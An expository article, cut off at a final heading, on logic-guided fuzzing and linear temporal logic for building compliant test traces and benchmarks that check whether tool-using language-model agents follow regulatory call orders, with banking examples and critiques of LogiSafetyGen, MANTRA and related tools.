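# Logic-Guided Fuzzing for Generating Safety-Critical Test Traces of AI Systems

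## Fuzzing, execution traces and rules about order

Logic-guided fuzzing is a method for testing software and AI systems. A generator automatically produces sequences of actions, and rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, determine which sequences it keeps or pursues. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) named the method in *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* and used it to write test cases for language models that use software tools in banking, telehealth and smart homes. Fuzzing itself goes back to the 1980s, and temporal logic entered computer science in the 1970s as a way to specify programs with several processes running at once.

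### From random inputs to greybox fuzzing

Fuzzing a program means running it on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Barton Miller assigned this as a project in his operating systems class at the University of Wisconsin in 1988. The project's tool fed random input and random command-line options to standard Unix utilities and crashed 25 to 33 percent of them.

That tool was a blackbox fuzzer, meaning it used no knowledge of the code under test. Whitebox fuzzers analyse the code, for instance by working out which inputs would take which branch. They can reach bugs deep inside a program, but the analysis is slow, and random inputs sometimes find more bugs in the same time.

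Greybox fuzzing lies in between. The fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, called seeds, and makes new inputs by mutating them, which means flipping bits, overwriting bytes, and deleting or duplicating blocks. A modified compiler inserts small counters into the program beforehand, so each run records which parts of the code it executed. When a mutated input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds and mutates it too. If a program makes several checks in a row, the fuzzer can therefore keep an input that passes one check and mutate it until it passes the next, whereas a blackbox fuzzer would have to generate an input that passes all of them by chance.

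*Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) identifies two differences between the greybox and blackbox loops: the check on whether an input is interesting enough to keep, and energy, the number of new inputs made from a given seed. A blackbox fuzzer mutates all its seeds equally, while a greybox fuzzer gives some seeds more energy than others. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free tool from 2013 on which many later fuzzers build, sets a seed's energy from its running time, the code it covers and when the fuzzer generated it. In practice, according to *Smart Greybox Fuzzing* (2018), AFL favours seeds that are small and run quickly.

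Coverage is a sensible guide for finding crashes, since a fault in code that never runs cannot cause one. It is a weaker guide for finding other kinds of faults.

### Why a crash is easy to recognise and a broken rule is not

Every test needs an oracle, a way of deciding whether the run passed or failed. Miller's class used a very simple oracle that failed a utility if it crashed or hung and passed it otherwise. It works for any program, even if the tester does not know what the program is for.

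Suppose a bank lets an AI agent operate customer accounts through four calls, `login`, `verify_identity`, `transfer` and `log_transfer`. The bank has two rules. The agent must verify the customer's identity before making a transfer, and it must log every transfer afterwards. If the agent skips the verification, nothing crashes. Every call returns normally and the money arrives, so the session looks successful to anyone who checks only the balance.

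Ordinary software fails in this way too. In *Linear-time Temporal Logic guided Greybox Fuzzing*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2022) describe a file server that let clients copy files without logging in successfully. The copying was normal, and the fault was the missing login. They write that greybox fuzzing scales to large systems but is mostly useful for simple oracles such as crashes and overflows. Coverage feedback does not help much either. A transfer before verification may execute exactly the same code as a transfer after it, in which case a coverage-guided fuzzer records no new coverage and discards the input.

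So the tester has to supply a record of the order in which events occurred and an exact statement of which orders the rules permit, neither of which a crash oracle needs.

### Execution traces

An execution trace is the ordered record of what a system did in one run. The banking agent's trace is a list of calls, and a drone's might be a series of sensor readings and control values.

A trace is valid if the system can execute each action in the state where it occurs. Suppose the bank's software refuses every other action until `login` succeeds, but then accepts a transfer whether or not `verify_identity` has run. A trace that starts with `transfer` is invalid. The trace `login`, `transfer` is valid because the software accepts it, even though it breaks the bank's rules.

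A compliant trace satisfies every rule in force. Validity and compliance are independent. For example, the trace `verify_identity`, `transfer`, `log_transfer` follows both of the bank's rules but cannot run because it has no login. A usable reference solution for a test must be both valid and compliant.

A test trace should also be safety-critical, which means that it reaches a point where a rule limits what the system may do next. The banking agent reaches such a point as soon as it has logged in, when the software would accept a transfer but the rule forbids one. It reaches another after each transfer, when it may no longer end the session without a log entry. A trace in which the agent only reads exchange rates could be valid and compliant but would test neither rule.

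### The two rules in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) turns such rules into formulas that a program can check. It treats a trace as a row of positions and states which basic facts hold at each one. In the banking example the only fact at a position is the name of the call made there. Formulas combine these facts with the usual "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→) and with operators that look along the trace. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define them for traces that end, as an agent's session does:

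- □φ, "always φ", is true at a position if φ holds there and at every later position up to the end of the trace.
- ◇φ, "eventually φ", is true if φ holds there or at some later position before the trace is over.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", is true if ψ holds there or at some later position, and φ holds at every position from here up to, but not including, that one.

Many authors write G for □ and F for ◇. Both operators can be defined using until, with ◇φ short for "true U φ" and □φ short for ¬◇¬φ. A formula is true of a whole trace if it is true at the first position.

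The bank's first rule is a precedence rule: action B may not happen until action A has happened. In the form that Song and colleagues use, it reads

¬((¬verify_identity) U transfer)

The part inside the outer brackets describes a transfer with no verification before it, and the leading ¬ forbids this. The second rule is a response rule, which means that whenever A happens, B must happen later.

□(transfer → ◇log_transfer)

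Four short traces show how the formulas behave.

| Trace | Calls in order | Precedence rule | Response rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full session | login, verify_identity, transfer, log_transfer | holds | holds |
| Early transfer | login, transfer, verify_identity, log_transfer | broken | holds |
| Unlogged transfer | login, verify_identity, transfer | holds | broken |
| No transfer | login, verify_identity | holds | holds |

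In the early-transfer trace, `transfer` is at the second position and only `login` comes before it, so no verification precedes the transfer. The until-formula is therefore true, and the precedence rule, which is its negation, is false. A checker that only tested whether each call occurred would pass this trace, because it contains the same four calls as the full session. In the unlogged-transfer trace, `verify_identity` comes before `transfer`, so the until-formula is false and the precedence rule holds. But the response rule is false, because a transfer occurs at the third position and there is no log entry at that position or later.

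The no-transfer trace satisfies both formulas only because the situation they govern never arises, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. This is harmless in a customer's session, but a test suite could consist entirely of such traces and still show perfect compliance.

The formulas also permit some things that a bank might not. One verification at the start of a session is enough for every later transfer. Two transfers followed by a single `log_transfer` satisfy the response rule, because each has a log entry after it. A bank that wanted one entry per transfer would need a different formula.

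### Safety and liveness

The two rules differ in when a violation becomes visible. Leslie Lamport introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" for this difference in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A safety property rules out some bad event, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They model a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state for ever) and a property P as a set of such runs. Write σᵢ for the first i states of a run σ. Then P is a safety property if

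for every run σ outside P there is an i such that, for every continuation β, the run σᵢβ is also outside P.

In other words, each violation has an identifiable moment after which nothing can repair it. P is a liveness property if

for every finite beginning α there is a continuation β such that αβ is in P.

Here no beginning is ever beyond repair.

The precedence rule is a safety property. If the agent calls `login` and then `transfer`, those two calls prove a violation, because a later verification would come too late. The response rule is a liveness property that Alpern and Schneider discuss under the name "leads-to". The log entry could come at any point after the transfer, so no finite prefix of an open-ended run can prove that the rule was violated.

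Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of one of each. Their example is until: "φ until ψ" forbids a lapse of φ before ψ and also requires that ψ eventually happen. A more obvious way to write the bank's first rule is (¬transfer) U verify_identity, which gives the right answer on the full session. On a session that consists only of `login`, however, it reports a violation because verification never happens, even though no money has moved. The negated form above drops that requirement and only forbids a transfer before verification.

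De Giacomo and Vardi point out that the word liveness fits less well on traces that end, since mathematicians often define a liveness property as one that cannot be checked within any finite run. Once the banking session is over, the unlogged transfer has plainly broken the response rule. For sessions still in progress, which are harder to judge, *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) uses three verdicts. A formula is true of a partial trace if every continuation satisfies it, false if no continuation does, and inconclusive otherwise. The paper also shows how to turn a formula into a monitor, a small machine that reads the trace step by step and reports true or false as soon as either is certain.

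Such a monitor works well for the precedence rule. On the early-transfer trace, it reports false at the second call. On the full session, it reports true at the second call, the verification, because no later transfer can violate the rule. For the response rule, it always reports "inconclusive", because at any point a final log entry would satisfy the rule and one more transfer without an entry would violate it. Testers of a response rule therefore have to fix where the run ends or find other evidence that the missing event will never come.

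### Model checking, runtime verification and fuzzing

Two older techniques also check systems against temporal formulas. Model checking starts from a model of the system, a precise description of its states and the steps between them, and examines every execution the model allows. If none breaks the formula, this proves that the model satisfies it, which testing cannot do. But the number of states can grow too large to search, and software with unbounded data has infinitely many. Model checkers then merge states to form a coarser model, and Meng and colleagues note that a violation found in the coarser model may not exist in the real program. Model checking also requires a model to begin with, which is a problem when the tester can only observe the system from outside.

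Runtime verification needs no model of the system. A monitor reads a run of the real system, live or from a recording, and gives a verdict on that run. Checking whether one execution is permitted is far easier than checking whether all of them are. However, Bauer and colleagues state that runtime verification does not cover supplying a suitable set of inputs. Meng and colleagues observe that testers usually write the inputs by hand or generate them at random, so finding a violation may take much effort and many useless runs. If the banking agent verifies customers in every monitored run, the monitor will report no violation, even if the agent skips verification at other times.

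Logic-guided fuzzing uses the same monitor but also searches for runs worth monitoring. It checks only the runs it tries, so even several weeks of fuzzing without a violation does not show that none exists.

One way to steer the search with a formula is to build traces that obey it. For example, if a generator has produced `login` and proposes `transfer` as the next call, the monitor reports a violation of the precedence rule, and the generator tries `verify_identity` instead. LogiSafetyGen, the system of Song and colleagues, makes reference solutions this way for its tests of language models. Such a trace provides evidence about a model only after a tester gives the model the corresponding task and compares its behavior with the trace.

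A fuzzer can also search for traces that violate the formula. It then runs the system under test and uses progress towards a violation as feedback, much as AFL uses new code coverage. An input that activates a transfer the system does not log is worth keeping and extending, even if it covers no new line of the program. Meng and colleagues built LTL-Fuzzer on top of AFL to search network software for violations in this way. Its result is the violating trace, a concrete input that developers can use to reproduce the fault.

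## Turning a written regulation into a formula

A search for compliant or violating traces does not check the formulas it uses, so a mistake in a formula affects every test built on it. Meng and colleagues wrote the formulas for LTL-Fuzzer by hand. To cover whole regulations, Song and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5-mini, draft the formulas for LogiSafetyGen from three documents. The banking tests are based on the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), the telehealth tests on the Security Rule under the US health-privacy law HIPAA, and the smart-home tests on ETSI EN 303 645, a European security standard for internet-connected household devices.

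### From legal text to template

The model first breaks the document into atomic rules, each stating one constraint. It discards rules that fall outside the scope of the test domain and removes duplicates. It then has to fit each remaining rule into one of two templates:

¬((¬P₁) U P₂)

□(P₁ → ◇P₂)

These are the bank's precedence and response rules with P₁ and P₂ in place of the names of calls. Song and colleagues call the first template an operational restriction and the second "instruction adherence". They chose these two because earlier work had found they were the dominant forms of compliance rule in business. Limiting the model to two templates also prevents it from misplacing an operator or a bracket, since it only picks a template and fills two slots.

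It can still fill a slot with a call that does not exist, such as `verify_user` in a system whose actual call is `check_auth`. A conventional program, the signature validator, therefore compares every name in a formula with the tool schema, the list of calls the system offers, and drops the formula if a name is missing. This ensures that the fuzzer can evaluate the formula, but it does not test what the formula means. If the model swapped the two slots in the bank's precedence rule, the result would be

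¬((¬transfer) U verify_identity)

Both names exist, so the validator would keep a rule that bars the agent from verifying anyone until money has moved.

Formulas that each pass this test can also conflict with one another. Suppose one rule requires a notification after every change to a patient's record, and another requires a change to the record after every notification, to note that it was sent. Once either event has occurred, no session that ends can satisfy both rules.

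### What the review of the formulas measured

Because of such risks, Song and colleagues each independently examined every candidate formula across three rounds and kept only those they all agreed on. They kept 73.9 percent of the candidates over the three domains, and they conclude that the pipeline can turn policies into "legally sound" logic.

The figure only weakly supports that conclusion because it measures agreement within the team that built the system. Unanimity makes it harder for a doubtful formula to pass, but people who read an article of law the same way will agree on the formula even if a regulator would not. The paper reports no review by an outside lawyer. It also does not give the number of candidates or show an extracted formula beside its source article. The reviewers judged the rules that the model had extracted, and the paper does not count the obligations that the model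 missed.

Human reviewers rejected about a quarter of the formulas, even though the model had only two templates to fill. The remaining formulas are best understood as one research team's reading of the three documents, and a test based on them measures whether a language model conforms to that reading.

### What the two templates leave out

The templates can leave out much of a regulation, as PSD2 shows. Article 97 requires "strong customer authentication" when a customer initiates an electronic payment. This means checking at least two independent factors, such as a password and a phone. For remote payments, the provider must also link the authentication to a specific amount and payee.

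In the banking example, one call to `verify_identity` satisfies the precedence rule for the whole session, so the agent may then send any sum to anyone, even from another customer's account. The formula contains only the names of calls, so verifying Alice counts as the check for a transfer of Bob's money.

A richer formula could repair part of this. Write ○φ, "next φ", for the statement that there is a next position and φ holds there. Then

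□(transfer → ¬○((¬verify_identity) U transfer))

forbids a second transfer unless a new verification comes between the two. Together with the original precedence rule, it demands one verification per transfer. But no formula over call names alone can require that the verified customer and the paying customer be the same person. Song and colleagues concede this limit. Their rules cover the order of calls and cannot examine arguments, for instance whether the amount of a transfer is within a safe limit.

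Exemptions often depend on such details. Article 16 of the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which supplements PSD2, lets a provider skip strong authentication for a remote payment of up to €30. The customer's earlier remote payments since the last authentication must either total no more than €100 or number no more than five. A long nested LTL formula can express the five-payment limit, but neither template can. No formula that uses only call names can express the €30 or €100 limit.

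The template therefore produces both false alarms and missed violations. It reports a violation when an agent makes a €12 payment without authentication, which the exemption may allow. It reports compliance when an agent authenticates a customer once and then makes two payments of €5,000, although Article 97 would normally require a second authentication. The thresholds are in the delegated regulation, not the directive, so a model given only PSD2 cannot extract them.

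Deadlines are also difficult to formalise. Article 73 of PSD2 generally requires a provider to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The response template can express that a refund must follow a report of fraud, but a refund a month later would satisfy that formula.

| Requirement | Either template | LTL over call names | What the formula would need |
|---|---|---|---|
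| Verify before the first transfer | yes | yes | nothing more |
| Verify again before each transfer | no | yes | nothing more |
| Verify the customer whose account pays | no | no | arguments of calls |
| Exempt small payments | no | no | amounts and running totals |
| Refund by the next business day | no | no | clock times |

A tester can get around some of these limits by defining extra facts, such as "this transfer exceeds €30", and using them in formulas the same way as call names. Someone then has to write the code that computes each fact, and mistakes in that code can also make the translation wrong.

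### Mistakes in translation

*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou et al., 2026) describes manual translation into temporal logic as slow and error-prone, even for experts in formal methods, and adds that language models often produce incorrect formulas. Ambiguous English is part of the problem. For example, one aircraft requirement in the paper begins "Exceeding sensor limits", and a translator has to decide whether the rule applies the first time a reading exceeds the limit or every time. The two choices lead to different formulas.

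Research papers on this subject contain mistakes of their own. Kang and Lo (2020), in *Adversarial Specification Mining*, want to state that event *b* never comes immediately after event *a*, ignoring any events *p* without side effects that occur in between. Reduced to a single such event, their formula is

□(a → ○(p U ¬b))

The trace *a, p, b* should break the rule, but the formula holds because "p U ¬b" is already true at the second position, where *p* occurs and *b* does not. The intended rule is □(a → ¬○(p U b)). Kang and Lo score traces for this rule with a separate procedure, so the error may not have affected their results. They also report that earlier researchers used templates for "immediately followed by" that real software could never satisfy, because a caller can always make another call in between.

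Another example comes from Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*. Their system, AutoSafeLTL, translates driving tasks into LTL and then checks that every trace the translation permits is also permitted by a set of safety rules. They report that none of the final formulas violated those rules. But the system assumes that the safety rules themselves are correct, and the rule in their running example is an odd one. Its conclusion is

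□(straight_1km ∧ arrive_destination)

where ∧ means "and". This would require the car to be arriving at its destination at every moment of the trip. A proof that a plan complies with such a rule is worth little as evidence of safe driving.

These cases show that specialists make such errors, but not how often. Song's team rejected about a quarter of the formulas written by the language model GPT-5-mini, and a larger system using GPT-5.4, described below, discarded more than half of its candidate tests. These figures are only a rough guide to the models' error rates, because reviewers and programs may reject a candidate for other reasons.

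### Judging traces instead of formulas

People usually find it easier to decide whether one sequence of events is acceptable than whether a formula captures all the acceptable ones. ARTEMIS, a system by Mendoza and colleagues, therefore has users review individual sequences. A language model first rewrites a requirement in a restricted form of English, in which each permitted phrase has a fixed translation into logic. If the requirement is ambiguous, the model produces several candidates. ARTEMIS then searches for a distinguishing trace, which satisfies some candidates and violates others, and shows it to the user, who decides whether the system under design should be allowed to behave that way.

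For two candidates Φ₁ and Φ₂, a distinguishing trace is any trace that satisfies

(Φ₁ ∧ ¬Φ₂) ∨ (¬Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂)

where ∨ means "or". For the two versions of the bank's precedence rule, (¬transfer) U verify_identity and ¬((¬verify_identity) U transfer), the session that consists only of `login` is such a trace. A compliance officer who has never seen LTL can say at once that such a session is harmless.

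An earlier tool compared candidates in pairs and needed up to n − 1 answers to choose among n. ARTEMIS picks traces that eliminate about half of the remaining candidates whichever way the user answers, so 16 candidates take about four answers instead of up to 15. It also builds traces for fragments of a requirement, so each trace has few variables. On five sets of requirements from safety-critical fields, Mendoza and colleagues report 1.57 times the translation accuracy of earlier tools. For requirements with more than ten candidates, manual effort fell by a factor of 2.52 on average.

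The method could improve a review like LogiSafetyGen's, because a lawyer could answer the questions directly. But it can only choose among the candidates the model has produced. If every candidate ignores an exemption, no two candidates will disagree about an exempt payment, so the user will never see one.

### Comparing two readings of one manual

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate the same text into two different forms and a solver to find where the translations disagree. The inputs are a procedural manual and a tool schema. The system selects related passages from the manual, and the model invents a scenario to which they apply, with named people, items and quantities.

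A regulation can be translated into a list of checks on the agent's trace. A check can require a call, forbid it, or require it to come before or after another call, and it can specify arguments. In one scenario, an employee working from home needs a laptop that costs $2,150. The manual has special delivery rules for hardware over $2,000 and for residential addresses, so the checks require a call to `set_delivery_options` with the item's value and a flag for a residential address. Because the scenario fixes the amount, the check needs no arithmetic. This avoids much of the limitation imposed by LogiSafetyGen's two templates, but each scenario needs new checks.

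The other translation is a world model, which describes the system's state and how each tool changes it. Every tool has preconditions, which must hold before the call, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. For example, the tool that assigns a warehouse worker to fetch an item might require the item to be in stock.

An SMT solver then compares the two. Such a program takes a logical formula about numbers, strings and similar data and either finds values that make it true or shows that there are none. Write C for the checks, and divide the world model into the preconditions of the tools that the checks mention (W_pre), the postconditions of those tools (W_post) and the rules for all other tools (W_other). The solver looks for a trace of at most 16 calls, starting from the state that the scenario describes, that satisfies

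C ∧ W_other ∧ W_post ∧ ¬W_pre

The solver searches for a trace that passes every check even though it calls a tool whose precondition does not hold. If such a trace exists, either the checks are too weak or the world model is too strict. A language model judges which needs repair and proposes an edit, and then the solver runs again, for up to five rounds.

A second search looks for checks that are too strict. For each check cⱼ, the solver looks for a trace that the world model W allows and that passes every check except cⱼ:

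W ∧ (all checks other than cⱼ) ∧ ¬cⱼ

If it finds one, the language model decides whether to remove cⱼ.

In one example, a request for a computer monitor, the first set of checks required the agent to call `check_inventory` and `assign_warehouse_picker` but did not fix their order. The solver found a trace that made the two calls in the wrong order, and the system added a check named "precedes". Unlike the precedence template, this kind of check fails if either call is missing, so an agent cannot pass it by doing nothing. But it is weaker than the template in another way, because the formula that Anand and colleagues give for it requires only that some inventory check come before some assignment. The trace `assign_warehouse_picker`, `check_inventory`, `assign_warehouse_picker` would pass, although its first call breaks the rule. Another round of the search should find this trace, since the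 world model forbids that first call.

The model generated 703 test cases across six domains, but only 297 passed both searches. Anand and colleagues inspected all 297 by hand, edited some and removed 12, which left 285. They had also tried smaller models for generation, and with one of them, Qwen3.6, only 11 of 48 scenarios passed within 13 rounds.

Agreement between the two translations is better evidence the more independent they are. The same model writes both from the same passages, so it could misread a sentence the same way twice, and the solver would find no conflict. Anand and colleagues report no case of this in their inspection, but they did find a closely related fault. In a domain based on the doctor's job in a video game, the selected passage recommended cookies as an example of a high-glucose food for diabetic patients, and the generated check accepted only cookies. The manual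 listed other suitable foods outside the selected passage, and they had to correct the check by hand.

Other faults came from matching arguments exactly. Some checks would have failed an agent for writing "United Kingdom" instead of "UK" in an address. A rule that cabin crew must not tell passengers about a bomb threat could not be expressed in the check language, because forbidding all announcements would be too broad and forbidding one particular sentence would be useless.

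At least one printed example seems to contain an error despite the inspection. A patient in the same video game has a faint glow, for which the manual prescribes anti-radiation medication. The printed checks require the agent to give `bed_rest` instead. If the benchmark contains the same checks, an agent that follows the manual will fail them.

The manuals also differ from legislation. They include a synthetic company procedure, an airline cabin-safety handbook of 16,644 words, the guide to the video game, and service policies for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. None of them is a statute like PSD2, whose exceptions are in a separate legal act.

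### How agents performed on MANTRA's tasks

Anand and colleagues ran six small or mid-sized language models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several open models, five times on each of the 285 tasks. Qwen3.6 did best overall, but no model had a very high compliance rate. On the telephone company's tasks, where GPT-5.4-mini was strongest, it complied in 56.8 percent of single attempts and in all five attempts on 45.2 percent of the tasks.

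The agents failed 10,895 individual checks. In 58 percent of these failures, the agent never made a required call with the right arguments, and in another 18 percent it never made the call that an ordering check referred to. Forbidden calls account for 20 percent. The agent made the right calls in the wrong order in only 2 percent, but this figure may understate how often agents broke precedence rules. If an agent transfers money without ever verifying the customer, it has broken such a rule, but MANTRA's categories would count this as a missing call.

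Agents most often left out lookup calls, such as checking stock or reading an order's details. In one retail task, a customer asks to swap an item in an order. Qwen3.6 made six lookups in every attempt, found that the order could no longer be changed, and correctly left it unchanged. Qwen3 8B and Gemma4 8B read the order, immediately tried to modify it, and failed all five attempts.

### Trying to refute a rule

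DICE, Kang and Lo's system, starts without written rules. It runs an existing set of tests on a piece of software, records the traces, and collects every rule of six fixed forms, including precedence and response, that the traces support and never contradict. Many of these rules hold only because of how the tests were written. For example, if every test fills a container with `push`, the traces will support the rule that a container can be non-empty only after a call to `push`.

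DICE therefore generates new tests that try to break each rule. It evolves a population of tests, keeping and mutating those with the lowest cost for some rule. For precedence and response rules the costs are:

- 0 if the test's trace breaks the rule
- 0.33 if the trace supports the rule
- 0.66 if it does neither but contains one of the rule's two events
- 1 if it contains neither event

A trace that supports the rule is preferable to an unrelated one because it is often one change away from a counterexample. In the container example, a test might create the container, call `push` and observe that the container is not empty. Replacing `push` with `pushAll`, which adds several items at once, refutes the rule. True rules have no counterexample, so DICE stops searching after 100 generations without finding one.

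Kang and Lo tested the search on three Java classes for which human experts had marked every possible rule as true or false. DICE refuted more than 93 percent of the 1,865 false rules, leaving 125. EvoSuite, the standard test generator on which DICE builds, left 557. But the experts had marked only 133 rules as true, so nearly half of the rules left after DICE's search were still false.

DICE also combines the traces and surviving rules into a model of the permitted call orders. On 11 classes, these models had an average F-measure (which combines precision and recall) of 87.8 out of 100, compared with 68.4 for an earlier tool, DSM. Most of that gain does not come from trying to refute rules, since the same model-building step still scored 84.1 with traces from plain EvoSuite instead of DICE's.

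Refutation of this kind cannot validate a legal rule, because DICE learns which orders of calls the software accepts, and a regulation may forbid some of them. If the bank's software accepts a transfer without verification, DICE would find that trace and delete the precedence rule, even though the trace is the violation that a compliance test should catch. The method suits rules that the software enforces, such as the requirement that `login` come before any other call. A generator needs those rules too, because a trace that breaks one will not run.

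## Building traces that obey every rule

LogiSafetyGen's generator uses two sets of rules, the preconditions in the tool schema and the formulas drawn from the regulation. Song and colleagues produce a reference solution by searching for a trace that satisfies both. Their generator, about 3,600 lines of code, builds the trace one call at a time and immediately discards any call that breaks a rule.

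### The search

At each step, the generator has the trace so far and the current state of the simulated software, such as who is logged in. It picks a possible next call at random, then checks that the call can be executed in the current state and that the trace with the call added passes an LTL monitor. If either check fails, the generator prunes the call, which also rules out every trace that would have continued from it. If no call passes, the generator backtracks by removing the last call in the trace and trying a different one. It stops when the trace reaches a target length.

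In pseudocode the search looks like this:

```
extend(trace, state):
    if trace has reached the target length:
        return trace if it satisfies every formula, otherwise fail
    for each call, in random order:
        if a precondition of call does not hold in state: skip it
        if the monitor rejects trace + call: skip it
        result = extend(trace + call, state after call)
        if result is a trace: return result
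    return fail
```

Song and colleagues describe everything here except the check on the finished trace, which the banking example will show to be necessary.

Suppose the target length is four. The bank's software works as before, except that it also refuses a second login and refuses `log_transfer` unless there has been a transfer since the last log entry.

The search starts with an empty trace. Only `login` can run, so the generator adds it. For the next position, it draws `transfer`. The software would accept this call, but the trace `login`, `transfer` breaks the precedence rule, so the generator prunes it. It then draws `log_transfer`, which fails its precondition because there is nothing to log. The remaining option, `verify_identity`, passes both checks, so the trace becomes `login`, `verify_identity`. The monitor has forced the generator to put the safety step where the regulation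 requires it.

### A log entry that has not happened yet

For the third position the generator draws `transfer` again. Whether it can accept the call depends on how the monitor treats unfinished traces. Song and colleagues define the safety check as

V_safe(τ) = True ⟺ τ ⊨ φ for every formula φ

where τ is the trace including the new call, and τ ⊨ φ means that φ is true of τ.

Taken literally, this check rejects the transfer because no log entry follows it yet. It would reject a transfer at any other position too, because a newly added call is always the last one in the trace. The search could then return only one four-call trace, a login followed by three verifications, and no reference solution could contain the event that triggers a response rule.

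This happens because the usual definitions of LTL on finite traces apply to completed traces, but the generator checks unfinished ones. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) raises the same objection to using these definitions in runtime verification, where a monitor observes only a prefix of a longer behaviour. Leucker's *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification* lists two principles that a monitor for unfinished traces should follow. Impartiality means the monitor gives no final verdict while some continuation could still lead to a different one. Anticipation means it gives the final verdict as soon as every continuation would lead to the same one. The literal check violates impartiality, since one more call would repair the trace.

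The three verdicts of Bauer and colleagues, described earlier, follow both principles. A generator that uses them rejects a call only if the verdict on some formula is "false", so the transfer passes. But the verdict on the response rule is always "inconclusive", so the generator cannot use it to determine whether a log entry is still due. Such formulas are common. When Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from a widely used collection of specification patterns, nearly half of the monitors could only ever return "inconclusive".

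Those verdicts are also defined for runs that continue forever, whereas a banking session ends. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) considers business processes, in which both the observed trace and its continuation are finite. For such traces, *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) distinguishes four verdicts. A formula is temporarily satisfied if it is true of the trace so far but some continuation would make it false, and temporarily violated if it is false so far but some continuation would make it true. It is permanently satisfied or permanently violated if no continuation can change its value.

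| Trace so far | Precedence rule | Response rule |
|---|---|---|
| login | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| login, verify_identity | permanently satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| login, verify_identity, transfer | permanently satisfied | temporarily violated |
| login, verify_identity, transfer, log_transfer | permanently satisfied | temporarily satisfied |

With these verdicts, the generator can reject a call only when some formula is permanently violated, and accept a finished trace only when no formula is violated at all. The transfer therefore passes. If the generator next draws `verify_identity`, that call also passes, but the trace now has four calls and no log entry, so it fails the final check. The generator backtracks, draws `log_transfer` instead, and returns `login`, `verify_identity`, `transfer`, `log_transfer`. Without the final check, it would have returned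 the trace with the unlogged transfer as an example of correct behavior.

Song and colleagues do not say which reading their code uses. The paper's formula follows the literal reading, and its explanation covers only safety steps that must come before a business action. Their test results suggest the code is more lenient. The language models under test often broke response rules, and a model can break such a rule only by making the call that triggers it. If no reference trace had contained a triggering call, the tasks written from those traces would probably not have asked for one.

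A monitor of this kind takes little compute to run. *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking*, by Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, describes the usual method, which is to turn the formula into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads the trace. Bauer and colleagues note that in the worst case the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. LogiSafetyGen's templates need only three states for the precedence rule (not yet verified, verified, violated) and two for the response rule (no log entry due, log entry due).

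Monitors can also handle some of the rules that these templates leave out. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) applies the same four verdicts to formulas that contain linear arithmetic and can compare a variable's current value with its next one. Such a formula could keep a running total of small payments if the trace records the amounts.

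### What "by construction" guarantees

Song and colleagues describe the resulting traces as solvable, executable and "strictly compliant by construction". The four verdicts and the final check support this claim. A trace is valid because every call met its preconditions in the state where the generator placed it, and compliant because every formula is true of the finished trace. No one has to inspect the trace afterwards for nonexistent calls or missing verifications.

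The guarantee depends on the schema, the simulator and the formulas being correct. LogiSafetyGen takes its tool specifications from ToolEmu, a benchmark of emulated tools, and runs its traces in a mock environment. If a real bank also required the agent to register a payee before the first transfer, a trace that skipped this step would work in the simulator but fail at the bank. If the schema instead contains a precondition that the real software lacks, the generator never produces traces that violate it, even if they would work in the real software. This mistake is harder to notice because the missing traces leave no sign in the output. A wrong formula is worse because the generator builds the error into every reference solution. With the swapped formula from the previous section, which bars verification until money has moved, the search would reject the correct session and produce one that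 starts with an unverified transfer.

The construction does not ensure that a trace represents a sensible task. A session that verifies the same customer three times and then logs out may be valid and compliant, but few customers would ask for it. Song and colleagues use a language model to seed the scenarios, and they acknowledge that the model's creativity partly limits their initial variety.

### Dead ends

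The generator checks only the next call. Song and colleagues chose this over planning a whole trace in advance because solving the constraints for every possible combination of calls becomes intractable when the temporal rules are complex. However, a call can pass both checks and still make it impossible to finish the trace.

Suppose the bank adds a call `archive_records` that disables every call, including `log_transfer`, except ten harmless lookups. The generator is building a trace of ten calls and has reached `login`, `verify_identity`, `transfer`, `archive_records`. The monitor classifies the response rule as temporarily violated because the rule still allows a later log entry, even though the software will never accept one. Six positions remain, each with ten possible lookups, so the search tries 10⁶ sequences and rejects every one at the final check before it goes back to replace `archive_records`.

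A generator can avoid most of this work by recording failures. Lookups do not change the state, so the search can reach the same situation more than once. If it records that no completion exists from this state with a log entry due and a given number of calls left, it need not explore that situation again. It could also abandon a trace after a fixed number of failures and start again. The description of LogiSafetyGen's search includes neither measure nor any running times, so it is unclear how often dead ends occurred in the three domains.

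A stronger monitor would prevent the problem. Leucker describes a predictive semantics in which the monitor considers only the continuations that a model of the program allows. Given an accurate model of the bank's software, this monitor would report a violation as soon as the generator proposed `archive_records`. However, it would have to analyse the model together with the formula, which is the kind of advance planning that Song and colleagues wanted to avoid.

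Dead ends can also come from two rules that conflict. In the earlier example of a patient's record, every change requires a later notification and every notification requires a later change. If the generator runs a separate monitor for each rule, neither monitor reports a permanent violation, because one more call can always satisfy its rule. The search then tries every way of filling the trace and fails each time. A single monitor that checks both rules on finite traces would reject the first change at once. A combined monitor that uses the three verdicts of Bauer and colleagues would not detect the conflict, because an endless alternation of changes and notifications satisfies both rules.

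### Why the traces do not come out evenly

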